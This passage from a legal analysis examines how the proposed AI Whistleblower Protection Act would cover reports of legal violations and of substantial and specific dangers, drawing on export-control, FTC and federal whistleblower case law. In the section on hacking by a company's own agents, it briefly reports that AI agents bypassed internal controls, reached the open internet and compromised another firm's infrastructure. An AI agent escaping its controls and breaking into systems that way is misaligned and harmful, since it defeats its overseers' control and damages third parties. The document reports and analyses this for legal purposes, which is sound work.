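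Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to another law firm's analysis, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from everyone else that quickly, so it switched the models off worldwide. On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He withdrew the controls on June 30, after his department reviewed the national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

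The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a single company. Lawfare, a publication about national security law, notes that this avoids the delay of public notice and comment. The same conduct can therefore become a violation overnight. A foreign engineer's use of Fable 5 at Anthropic would not have been an export violation on June 11, but without a license it would have been one on June 13. The same use was lawful again in July, but a whistleblower who reported the June 13 use in July would still have been reporting a violation.

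That assumes the letter was valid, which lawyers doubt. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before applied these controls to a model as such, as distinct from the weights or code behind it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, adds that someone who sends a model a prompt never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The department could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person could laboriously work out the source code from it. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23 to have the order set aside.

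If the department had no authority to impose the requirement, breaching it did not violate federal law. The reasonable-belief rule should still protect the whistleblower, because an engineer could reasonably take an order signed by the Commerce Secretary to be binding. A company lawyer would face a higher standard under *Sylvester*, but even a lawyer could point out that experts disagreed.

A company that sent model weights to a foreign buyer would be easier to accuse of exporting something. The *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. But an export is illegal only if it needs a license the company does not have. In May 2025 the Commerce Department abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have created a control category for model weights, so the worker would have to find another rule requiring a license for that buyer or country.

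Export law also did not cover the problem that prompted the letter. An employee who reported the weak safeguards on June 11 would have had to rely on the danger branch of the definition.

### False statements to federal agencies

Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, even if a company had no duty to tell the agency anything. Suppose a company voluntarily sends federal officials a summary of its safety tests in which an executive has changed the share of dangerous requests the model answered from 30% to 3%. An analyst who reported the change would be describing a federal crime related to AI. Gitau and colleagues list "misrepresenting results to regulators" among the violations that outside evaluators are well placed to notice. But the bill as written would not protect those evaluators against the developer.

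A summary that left out the worst results would be a harder case. Courts generally treat silence as a crime under section 1001 only if the speaker had a legal duty to disclose, and AI companies have few such duties under federal law. The analyst would have a better argument if the summary falsely claimed to include every test.

### Hacking by a company's own agents

Merken and Scarcella report that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. A person who intentionally breaks into a computer commits a federal crime, but a model is not a person. They suggest that prosecutors could use existing fraud and computer-crime laws and argue that the company had knowingly or recklessly allowed the misconduct.

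An engineer who reported that managers had seen earlier escapes and kept running the agents without changes would therefore have a stronger claim than one who reported an unexpected accident. The second engineer might still reasonably believe that federal law was broken, because the law is untested and the same acts by a human would plainly be criminal.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. It mentions the use of AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. That wording fits a criminal who directs an agent better than it fits a developer that loses control of one.

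### No general federal duty to test models

None of these laws requires a company to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to hold back a model that could help someone kill many people. Merken and Scarcella found no federal law aimed specifically at the developers of highly capable AI. They add that a company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly if nobody's data leaked and no investor or customer was harmed. A bank's employees may be able to cite more federal law about the bank's lending software than a frontier researcher can about a model that gives good advice on making nerve gas.

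Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, objected to this arrangement soon after Grassley introduced the bill. In Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025), she argued that protecting whistleblowers while leaving the technology unregulated would put too much pressure on individual workers. She supports whistleblower protection but also wants clear rules for AI companies. Such rules would widen the federal-law branch, because each new federal duty would create another kind of violation to report.

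Congress has several proposals for such duties. Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would apply to companies that invest heavily in AI research, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

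If the FRONTIER Act became law, an engineer who reported that a company had hidden a critical incident from the Commerce Department could cite a federal violation. A duty of care would go further, because releasing a model without reasonable precautions could itself break the law. Congress does not appear to have enacted such a duty as of early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still treats a federal standard as something the new Congress could bring.

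### Voluntary commitments and early government access

Until Congress creates a duty, a company does not violate federal law merely by breaking a voluntary safety commitment. This includes commitments under the June 2026 executive order, which tells several agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to AI models. Developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or approval for releasing a model.

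Some critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary in practice. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, cites the export controls that the government imposed on Anthropic ten days after the order. Mayer Brown notes that another developer released its next models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

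Government pressure alone does not make a company's refusal a violation. If a company released a powerful model without offering the government early access, an employee who reported this would not be describing a breach of federal law, even if officials were angry. The employee would have a violation to report if the Commerce Department then sent the company an "is informed" letter and the company ignored it, or if the company joined the framework and lied to the government about the model.

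An employee might reasonably mistake the 30-day period for a legal requirement, because the framework is secret and a manager might describe the period that way to staff. An engineer who relied on that description would have a good argument for reasonable belief, but a member of the company's legal team would have a weaker one, because the order is public and section 3(c) is clear.

### Breaches of state law

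The federal-law branch does not cover breaches of state law. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and New York has a frontier safety law, the RAISE Act. A researcher who reported only a breach of either law would have no protection under this branch, however serious the breach. Sending the report to a state attorney general would not change this.

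In a July 2026 analysis from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Gitau and colleagues recommend extending section 2(2)(A) to violations of state laws on the development, deployment or use of AI. They would also add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients. As precedent, they cite the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers violations of "any law, rule, or regulation" without distinguishing federal law from state law. They argue that a federal law limited to violations of federal law would protect less than some state laws already do.

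They concede that the change "adds doctrinal complications" but do not list them. For one, Labor Department judges would have to interpret new state statutes before the states' own courts had done so. Judges might also have to decide first whether New York's law applied to a model that a company trained in Texas, tested in London and sold in New York. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the Whistleblower Protection Act covers only federal employees and does not involve the federal government in disputes between private companies and their staff.

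The reasonable-belief rule would reduce the first problem, because the judge would have to decide only whether a person with the worker's training could reasonably think the company had broken the state law, not what the law meant. The proposal would therefore be workable, though untidy.

Its value would depend on whether the state laws survive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an early version of the Obernolte and Trahan bill, and Stan reports that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress replaced state duties with similar federal ones, the federal-law branch would cover breaches of them without any amendment. If Congress only overrode the state laws, whistleblowers would have neither the state duties nor federal replacements to rely on.

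### A company that skips its promised tests

Suppose a company's published safety framework promises to test every new model before release for the ability to help make biological weapons. A competitor is about to launch, so the company releases its model with half the tests undone. A researcher writes to the legal department that the company has broken its framework, and the company fires the researcher a week later.

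That report describes a broken promise, and perhaps a breach of SB 53, but not a violation of federal law. To come within section 2(2)(A), the researcher would have to describe the same facts as deception. The framework is a public statement about what the company does before it releases a model. The company left it on its website after the launch, so customers could reasonably believe that the tests were complete. Some, such as a university that buys access for its students, might have chosen another model if they had known that tests were skipped. The federal violation would then be the misleading claim to customers, and the skipped tests would be the evidence that the claim was false.

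The company could point to any language saying that it "aims" to run the tests or reserves the right to change its approach. It could also argue that few customers read safety frameworks, so the claim did not affect their choices. The researcher's case would be much stronger if the company had announced at launch that the model had completed its biological testing, or if a salesperson had repeated the promise to the university.

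The researcher must also have believed, when making the report, that the company was breaking the law. The researcher does not need to name section 5 of the FTC Act, but one who was thinking only about biological weapons, and first heard about deceptive trade practices from a lawyer after being fired, may not meet this requirement. That researcher could still argue that the company really had broken section 5, since the bill also covers information about an actual violation, but this is harder to prove than a reasonable belief. A sentence in the original report stating that the company was misleading its customers about the tests would avoid most of this difficulty.

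If the company had instead removed the promise from the framework before the launch, the website would not contain a false claim. The researcher would then have to rely on the danger branch.

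## What "substantial and specific danger" means

Section 2(2)(B) of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act can protect a worker who reports a hazard that breaks no law. The danger must be "substantial and specific", and the employer must also have failed to respond to it appropriately. Congress first used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in 1978 to protect federal employees, and judges have since applied it to highway patrols, body armor and nuclear weapons. They have tended to favor warnings about harm that has already begun over warnings about rare disasters, even when the disaster would be enormous.

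### From federal employees to contractors

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 created the Merit Systems Protection Board, here called the merit board, to hear federal employees' appeals. It also protected employees who disclosed illegal conduct, gross mismanagement, gross waste or serious dangers to public health or safety. To illustrate what it meant by danger, a Senate committee said the Act would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency was doing too little for the environment. Judges still quote these examples.

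Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) cites surveys from the early 1980s in which 70% of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. The share who did not report it for fear of reprisal rose from 20% in 1980 to 37% in 1983. Congress responded with the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which kept the danger standard and made retaliation easier to prove.

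Congress later extended the standard to government contractors. In January 2007, the statute protecting defense contractors' staff, *Contractor employees* (2007), covered only reports of a "substantial violation of law" related to a contract. By 2010, Congress had added substantial and specific dangers to the statute (*Contractor employees*, 2010). The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2013 gave similar protection to the staff of other federal contractors and grantees, now in a section titled *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information*. The Energy Department's rule for its own contractors, *Protected conduct*, also covers danger "to employees".

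Some AI workers may already be protected when they report a substantial and specific danger. Section 4701 of title 10, which covers employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors, requires mismanagement to concern a contract or grant. The danger provision has no such limit in the official text on govinfo, the government's publications site. An engineer whose employer holds a Defense Department contract could therefore argue that the statute covers a report to Congress about a danger in any of the company's products. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove the need for a federal contract.

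### The police chief who warned about understaffing

Teresa Chambers became chief of the US Park Police in February 2002. The force guards the monuments and patrols federal parks and parkways around Washington. The next year the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for the force. Chambers told a *Washington Post* reporter and a House subcommittee staffer that she had too few officers and that this put the public at risk. Three days after the newspaper published her remarks in December 2003, her supervisor placed her on leave. The Interior Department removed her in July 2004.

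The merit board upheld the removal. It treated her warnings as a policy disagreement on which reasonable people could differ, and applied a rule that policy disagreements count only if the policy cannot reasonably be defended. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that this rule applied to gross mismanagement, a different kind of wrongdoing. The judges accepted that almost any decision about police budgets could create some risk to the public. But a debatable policy can still cause a danger, so the board had to look at the danger itself.

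The court listed three factors for doing so:

- how likely the harm is, since a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not count
- how soon it may come, since a harm in the near future counts for much more than one in the distant future
- how grave its consequences would be

Likelihood and timing affect whether a danger is specific, and gravity affects whether it is substantial. The court set no minimum probability, no time limit and no rule for weighing the factors against each other.

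Two years later, in its second *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* ruling (2010), the Federal Circuit overturned a central charge against Chambers based on one statement. She had said that accidents were rising on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where often only two officers were patrolling, half the recommended number. The court reasoned that accidents are a serious danger, that they had already increased, and that she had identified the cause. Her expertise in public safety made her belief reasonable, and her supervisor had acknowledged that staffing could affect traffic safety.

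In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the merit board then examined her other statements. The table combines the board's rulings with the court's.

| What Chambers said | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents had risen on a parkway with two officers instead of four | Yes | The harm had happened and had a specific cause |
| Drug dealers were retaking small parks after officers moved to the monuments | Yes | The harm had happened and had a specific cause |
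| With two officers on another parkway, police had to ignore drunk drivers | Yes | The danger to other road users already existed |
| Officers guarding monuments worked 12-hour shifts with few bathroom breaks | No | She gave no example of a resulting danger to the public |
| She feared that a visitor or employee would be hurt or killed | No | The fear was vague, with no facts to support it |
| Understaffing would "almost surely" cost a life or destroy a monument | No | The prediction was too speculative |

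The destruction of a monument, perhaps with visitors inside, would be far worse than a rise in traffic accidents, and Chambers called it nearly certain. She still lost on that statement because nothing else in her message allowed anyone to judge the prediction. The merit board accepted that there might be "a staffing level below which reasonable predictions of likely harm could be made", but she had not shown why she thought the force had fallen that low.

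Her general statements were more likely to be protected when she backed them with facts. The merit board protected her claim that parkway travelers were "in jeopardy" because it summarized what she had said about drunk drivers. In January 2011, more than seven years after the article, the board ordered the department to cancel her removal.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. The parkway ruling supports this, since a rise in road accidents was enough. But someone who warns of a catastrophe may find the test harder to meet, because catastrophes seldom leave the kind of evidence Chambers had.

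### The prison psychologist's memo

Richard Herman was chief psychologist at a federal prison camp on Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The camp had no room of its own for watching suicidal inmates and relied on an informal agreement to use one at the base hospital. In July 1997 Herman wrote to the associate warden that the camp should put the agreement in writing or consider building its own room. Two months later his superiors moved him to another prison as a staff psychologist, and he claimed this was retaliation.

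The Federal Circuit rejected his claim in *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999). The camp had access to a room, and Herman had criticized only the informality of the agreement, not its terms or the room itself. By his own account, an inmate would be in danger only if someone "dropped the ball". He had not identified any inmate who needed the room or was likely to, and the camp had not placed anyone on suicide watch for at least three years.

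Herman lost and Chambers won because more things still had to go wrong before the danger Herman described could cause harm. An inmate would have to become suicidal, the hospital would have to refuse or delay, and the camp would have to fail to find an alternative. In Chambers's case, officers were already missing from the parkways and drunk drivers were already on the road. The gravity of the harm does not explain the different outcomes, since a suicide is as grave as a fatal road accident.

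The three years in which the camp didn't need the room are weaker evidence than the court suggested. If the camp needed the room once every five years on average, at random times, it would still have about a 55% chance of not needing it in a given three-year period. An employer could still cite *Herman* to argue that an AI system with no accidents so far poses no specific danger, although a clean record is weak evidence against a rare hazard.

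### Harm that has not happened yet

The Federal Circuit's 2008 *Chambers* ruling described *Herman* as holding that the law does not protect disclosure of "a danger only potentially arising in the future". Read literally, this would exclude the reactor engineer in the Senate committee's own example, because a reactor with an inadequate cooling system may not have failed yet. The court's 2010 survey of earlier cases suggests a less strict rule, since employees had succeeded by showing either actual past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm".

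Two of the cases in the survey concerned future harm. In one, an Army designer of body armor warned that the mines soldiers faced were much more powerful than those he had been told to design for. The merit board ruled that his complaint was protected. In the other, an employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a plan to put people without suitable training or experience in charge of safety. The Federal Circuit found her account detailed enough that the merit board had to consider her case, though this did not mean she had won.

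In 2017 the Federal Circuit reached the opposite result in another nuclear case, in which an employee had warned that the government was losing some of its ability to detect nuclear blasts in space. In a later case, the court explained that that employee had not shown that harm to the public was "more than a possibility occurring at an undefined point in the future".

The soldiers in the body armor case were in danger just by doing their ordinary work. Weaker detection would matter only if someone first set off a nuclear weapon, and nobody could say when that might happen. A worker who warns about a future AI danger is therefore in a much better position if the system's normal use could cause the harm than if the harm depends on another event whose timing no one can predict.

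### Who would apply the phrase to AI

A worker with a claim under the bill would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in a federal district court, where either side could have a jury. Appeals from the department or the district court would go to the regional federal appeals courts, so an appeal in a case against a San Francisco company would usually go to the Ninth Circuit. The merit board would not decide cases under the bill, and ordinarily the Federal Circuit would not either.

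*Chambers* and *Herman* would therefore not bind anyone deciding these cases, but they would probably carry a lot of weight. When Congress reuses a phrase that judges have already interpreted, courts usually presume that it intended the same meaning. Gitau and colleagues note that "substantial and specific danger" comes with three decades of case law. They call the standard "demanding enough on its own", and the rulings on Herman's memo and Chambers's predictions support this.

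Courts outside the Federal Circuit already use its whistleblower rulings. In 2025 the Eleventh Circuit cited *Herman* on reasonable belief in a case against the Defense Department. In 2021 a federal court in San Diego drew on the same line of cases in a suit against a private company, Valiant Integrated Services. Neither citation concerned danger to the public, but both suggest that judges would look to these rulings before creating their own test.

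The Labor Department and the district courts could depart from the rulings, and AI gives them reasons to do so. The merit board reviews decisions by public officials, who have to divide limited budgets among competing public needs. Congress addressed a related concern in the Whistleblower Protection Act, which does not count a communication about a lawful policy decision as a disclosure unless the employee reasonably believes that it shows one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing, such as a substantial and specific danger. The AI bill has no such exclusion. A company could call an early product launch a business judgment, but the 2008 ruling in *Chambers* suggests that this would not defeat a report of a specific danger from the launch.

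A jury might also see the same facts differently from the merit board. Jurors who heard that a company had accepted a 1% chance of killing thousands of people might not consider that chance speculative, though lawyers who know the Federal Circuit's cases would immediately recognize the employer's argument that it is.

### What "national security" adds

The Whistleblower Protection Act and the contractor statutes cover danger to "public health or safety". The bill covers "public safety, public health, or national security", but does not define "national security". Many dangers, such as an attack on the power grid, threaten both public safety and national security. The addition matters most for harms that weaken the country without directly injuring anyone, such as when a flaw reveals military plans to a foreign government.

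It could also change how likely and how imminent a harm seems. The employee who warned about nuclear detection had to connect the lost capability to an injury to the public, which required a blast. Under a law that covered national security, the employee could argue that the lost capability was itself the harm and was already happening. Suppose an intelligence contractor uses AI to sort satellite images, and an analyst finds that it has begun to miss missile launchers. The analyst can report when the errors began and how many launchers the system missed, and can show that the country is already less able to see a threat without having to predict a war.

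The danger to national security would still have to be substantial and specific. A general claim that the United States is falling behind China in AI resembles the environmental employee's complaint in the Senate report, because it identifies no particular weakness. A report that a named system gives unauthorized foreign users access to a restricted military database would be much stronger.

Reports about national security are also more likely to involve classified information. The Whistleblower Protection Act has detailed rules on which secrets federal employees may disclose and to whom. The AI bill has no such rules and protects only a "lawful act", so a worker who sent classified material to an official not cleared to receive it could lose protection even if the danger was real.

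According to the Congressional Research Service, the Merit Systems Protection Board has not limited "public" to the population at large and has accepted dangers to a particular group, even within the government. In a case about violent patients, the board found that the prospect of injury to hospital staff was serious enough to be substantial. If Labor Department judges followed this approach, a report that a company's robots endangered its own warehouse workers could qualify, even though the bill, unlike the Energy Department's rule, does not mention employees.

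### Does "may pose" lower the bar?

The U.S. Senate bill covers a danger that the development, deployment or use of AI "may pose". The Whistleblower Protection Act has no equivalent of "may". Since courts try to give every word some effect, a worker could argue that Congress chose the word to protect warnings about less likely harms. An employer would answer that a danger is only a possibility of harm, so "may pose" is just a natural way to describe one.

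The worker's argument goes too far if it means that any possible danger is enough. Almost any technology may pose some danger, so "substantial and specific" would then exclude very little. The drafters also used more permissive language when they defined an AI security vulnerability as a lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire advanced AI, without requiring the lapse to be substantial or specific. They could have repeated that wording if they had wanted an equally low bar for dangers.

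But the employer's reading overlooks the difference between whether a system poses a danger and whether that danger will end in harm. Grammatically, "may" applies to whether the system poses a danger. The likelihood of harm still matters in deciding whether the danger is specific.

Suppose a chemical company plans to let an AI agent control the valves at one of its plants from next spring. In 200 simulated shifts, the agent opened the wrong valve three times, which would have released toxic gas at a real plant. An engineer reports the results in December. The company could quote the Federal Circuit's description of *Herman* and say that the danger is only potential, because the agent has not touched a real valve. The engineer would have a good argument that "may pose" includes this danger, since the bill covers dangers from "development" as well as use, and a system still in development often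 poses a danger only if someone later deploys it.

The engineer must still persuade a judge that the harm is likely enough, and the simulation helps. The agent failed in 1.5% of simulated shifts, so if real shifts were similar, a plant with three shifts a day could expect an error about every 22 days. If the engineer had run no tests and merely thought that AI agents were unreliable, the report would probably not qualify, even with the words "may pose" in the definition.

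This is the better reading of the phrase because it covers dangers that depend on a planned or foreseeable deployment, but does not protect speculation about their consequences. It would also help when test results conflict on whether a system has a dangerous ability. The reasonable-belief rule might protect the worker anyway, but with "may pose" no one would need to argue that the worker had made a mistake.

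### Three reports with invented numbers

The following example uses invented figures to compare the three factors with expected harm, which is the chance of an event multiplied by the number of people it would affect.

Three workers each tell Congress about a danger, and each believes the numbers they give. A warehouse worker says there is a 20% chance that the company's AI-guided robots will injure ten people within a month. An engineer at a chemical plant where an AI agent controls the valves says there is a 1% chance of a gas leak that kills 10,000 people within two years. A researcher says there is a 0.1% chance that the company's AI will help someone start a pandemic that kills two million people, but gives no date.

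| Report | Expected harm | Likelihood | Timing | Gravity | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 0.2 × 10 = 2 injuries | Fairly high | Within a month | Serious | Protected |
| Gas leak | 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 deaths | Low | Within two years | Very grave | Depends on the details |
| Pandemic | 0.001 × 2,000,000 = 2,000 deaths | Very low | No date | Extreme | Probably not protected |

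Ranking the reports by expected deaths gives the opposite order from the legal test in *Chambers*. The pandemic has 20 times the expected deaths of the gas leak, and the robots are far behind both. Under *Chambers*, the robot report is the easiest case, because a 20% chance of harm within a month is neither remote nor improbable, and the merit board's ruling on hospital staff suggests that the prospect of bodily injury is substantial.

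Multiplying probability by the number of victims lets a large death toll make up for a small probability, but the statute requires a danger to be both substantial and specific. The Federal Circuit counts gravity toward "substantial", and likelihood and timing toward "specific". Raising the pandemic's death toll from two million to 20 million would multiply the expected harm by ten without making the danger any more specific.

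The missing date also affects the calculation. The gas leak's 100 expected deaths over two years amount to 50 a year. If the 0.1% chance of a pandemic were spread evenly over ten years, it would amount to 200 expected deaths a year, but over 40 years it would also amount to 50. Congress would have much more time to prevent the pandemic risk spread over 40 years than the gas leak. Judges ask how soon a harm may come, and someone deciding what to do first would also need to know that.

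Judges also have reason to distrust very small probabilities. If a report estimates a probability of 0.1%, the true figure might be 0.01% or 1%, which would put the expected deaths anywhere from 200 to 20,000. If expected harm alone decided the question, a worker could always win by imagining a larger disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, four times the pandemic report's figure, and nobody could check the probability.

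However, a whistleblower law does not require a company to stop what it is doing. If a court wrongly protects a worker whose warning was mistaken, the company has to reinstate or compensate someone it wanted to dismiss, whereas wrongly refusing protection may lead other workers to keep a real warning to themselves. The more serious the possible harm, the stronger the case for accepting a lower probability of it, as long as the worker has evidence.

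The case law leaves room for this approach. The Federal Circuit described its factors as guides and has since held that the merit board can apply the standard without expressly going through them. The Senate report also supports this approach, because the committee's model of a warning worth protecting was a nuclear engineer's warning about a cooling system. Serious reactor accidents are rare, so such a warning might concern a very small annual risk. A judge who took that example seriously could not reject every report of an unlikely harm.

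The gas leak report is the most likely to qualify under this argument. If the engineer names the plant, explains how the agent confuses two valves and attaches the company's own estimate of the 1% risk, the report closely resembles the nuclear engineer's. The reasonable-belief rule would then protect the engineer even if a later study estimated the risk at 0.1%. If the engineer had instead guessed the 1% figure after reading about accidents elsewhere, the report would be closer to Chambers's prediction about the monuments.

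The researcher could improve the pandemic report without changing its 0.1% estimate. The estimate presumably rests on something the researcher has seen, such as tests in which the model gave dangerous instructions to 30 of 200 people posing as attackers. The researcher could describe those tests, state when the company plans to release the model, and explain what an attacker would still have to do. A judge might still find the pandemic too remote, but would have facts for assessing the prediction. Chambers did not provide such facts when she warned about the monuments.

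## The words "failure to appropriately respond", and drafts that leave them out

Section 2(2)(B) of the U.S. Senate bill defines the violation as "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, so a worker's report must cover both the danger and what somebody did, or didn't do, about it. The wording covers bad responses as well as silence. A company that investigates a hazard for a month and then ships the product unchanged may have failed to respond appropriately. The wording also doesn't specify who must have failed to respond. If a hospital kept using an AI triage tool after learning that it missed cases of sepsis, an employee of the tool's maker could report the hospital.

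The condition is easy to overlook. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the bill the "gold standard" and says it protects people who disclose information about a danger. Sayidali and colleagues describe its "defining feature" similarly. A worker who relied on either description might report a danger without mentioning the employer's response, and later have to explain in court why the report concerned a violation.

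### The case for deleting the words

Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting "failure to appropriately respond" so that the bill would protect disclosures of a substantial and specific danger regardless of how the company responded to it. They raise three objections to the phrase in their July 2026 analysis, which draws on research by the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment.

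The words "failure to appropriately respond" would require a whistleblower to establish both that the danger existed and that the response to it was inadequate. The inadequate response is often harder to establish, because an engineer who finds a flaw may know nothing about the meetings where lawyers and executives discussed what to do.

They also object that the bill does not define an "appropriate" response. They expect courts to take years to settle the meaning, and until then workers and their lawyers would not know which reports the law protects.

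They also object that the words give employers a built-in defense. A company could point to any response, "however cosmetic or insufficient", and argue that no violation had occurred. Protection would then depend on the quality of the employer's conduct, which is what the whistleblower is disputing. They accept that the drafters may have meant no harm by adding the words, but see no clear benefit in them.

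### Is the wording unprecedented?

Gitau and colleagues call the language unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. This seems right for ordinary reports, since the Whistleblower Protection Act, the contractor statutes and Sarbanes-Oxley's employee protections all lack such a condition. But Congress has used similar conditions for other purposes.

The Surface Transportation Assistance Act, for example, protects a truck driver who refuses to drive because of a hazardous vehicle, but only if the driver first asked the employer to correct the hazard and could not get it corrected. A driver who merely complains that a truck breaks safety rules does not have to show that the employer failed to fix it. The comparison supports the critics, because refusing to work costs an employer money at once and a report costs it very little, so there is better reason to give the employer a chance to fix the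 problem before a refusal.

Section 307 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which concerns lawyers who represent public companies, has the closest wording. A lawyer with evidence of a serious violation must take it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If that officer "does not appropriately respond", the lawyer must take it to the board or one of its committees. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule implementing this section, whether a response is appropriate depends largely on what the lawyer reasonably believes, for example that no violation occurred or that the company has adopted suitable remedies.

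Section 307 weakens the objection that "appropriate" has no meaning to start from. It is not a true precedent, though, because the response determines only where the lawyer must go next, not whether the lawyer's first report counted. Judges also have long experience of assessing employers' responses in harassment cases, where a company can often avoid liability by taking "immediate and appropriate corrective action". A court could borrow from either source, or look at the company's own safety framework. If the company had promised there to suspend a model that crossed a threshold, but left it running, a worker would have strong evidence that the response was inadequate.

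### What the reasonable-belief rule changes

The reasonable-belief rule covers the employer's response as well as the danger, because both are part of the definition of an AI violation. The worker therefore has to show only that it was reasonable to think the response was inadequate, not prove that it was. This is harder than showing a reasonable belief about the danger alone, but much easier than meeting the double burden that Gitau and colleagues describe.

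The rule also resolves some of the uncertainty about "appropriate" in the worker's favor. If engineers with the same training would disagree about whether a software patch was enough, a worker who thought it wasn't has a reasonable belief. For the same reason, a cosmetic response is a poor defense if the worker could reasonably see it as cosmetic.

The case is harder when the company responded but the worker did not know about it. Under *Sylvester*, the test is what a reasonable person in the worker's position would think, so a secret investigation should not count against her. Under *Lachance*, the imagined observer also knows facts that the employee could readily have found out, so a company could argue that she should have asked. A standing announcement that a safety committee reviews every report would strengthen that argument, even if the committee seldom met.

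The rule is least useful to a worker who has no belief about the company's response. Someone who discovered a danger an hour ago may expect the company to fix it.

### Why the drafters may have added the words

The sponsors do not appear to have explained the condition publicly. A June release from Senator Coons's office (2025) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, on employees' knowledge of "practices that may jeopardize public safety". Grassley describes whistleblowers as people who know that "something isn't right" in *ICYMI Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, a release from his office. Carson's remark fits a law about employers' behavior, and Grassley's would also fit a law about hazards, but neither mentions the condition.

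The most likely reason for these words is that whistleblower laws mostly protect accusations of wrongdoing. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* lists the failure to respond among the "specific categories of misconduct" the bill covers. Section 3 similarly calls the subject of internal reports "the misconduct" and protects mistaken reports only if they are about "conduct", which includes ignoring a flaw in a model even if it doesn't include the flaw itself.

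If Congress deleted the condition, it would also need to adjust section 3. That would be easy, since the Whistleblower Protection Act already protects information that an employee reasonably believes "evidences" a danger. The misconduct argument is a weak defense of the condition because the same Act covers dangers as well as misconduct. The Senate committee's reactor engineer did not have to accuse anyone of ignoring the cooling system.

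A better argument for the condition concerns people whose job is to find dangers. An AI company may employ testers who each file hundreds of reports a year. Without the condition, every serious report could be a protected disclosure, so almost any dismissal of a tester would come soon after one. Under the burdens of proof that the bill borrows, a worker has to show only that a report contributed to the dismissal, and close timing can be enough. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the tester anyway, which might be hard even if it had fired the tester for repeated absences. With the condition, routine reports that the company handled properly would not be protected.

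Congress handled a similar problem differently for federal employees. An employee whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing, and who made the disclosure as part of normal duties, must also prove that the agency acted in reprisal for it. A version of that rule for AI testers would address the problem without weakening protection for everyone else.

### An engineer dismissed on day 3

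Suppose a company sells an AI system that recommends drug doses in 40 hospitals. On day 1, one of its engineers discovers that the system reads some patients' weights in pounds as if they were kilograms, so it recommends about 2.2 times the correct dose for roughly 200 patients a day. She tells her manager that morning. The company dismisses her on day 3 and opens a review on day 10. The danger itself is an easy case under *Chambers*, because the harm is already happening and has a specific cause.

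If nobody at the company knew about the error on day 1, it is hard to say that anyone had failed to respond to it. The engineer could argue that testing should have caught it, but "respond" ordinarily implies knowing about the problem. She probably did not believe that anyone had failed to respond either, since she told her manager expecting him to act. Read literally, the bill does not protect her report.

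The answer changes if the company already knew. If a hospital pharmacist had complained a month earlier and the support team had closed the complaint without acting, there would have been an actual failure on day 1. Since the bill covers information "regarding" an actual violation, the engineer would be protected even if she had never heard of the pharmacist. Her lawyer would have good reason to search the company's records for earlier warnings.

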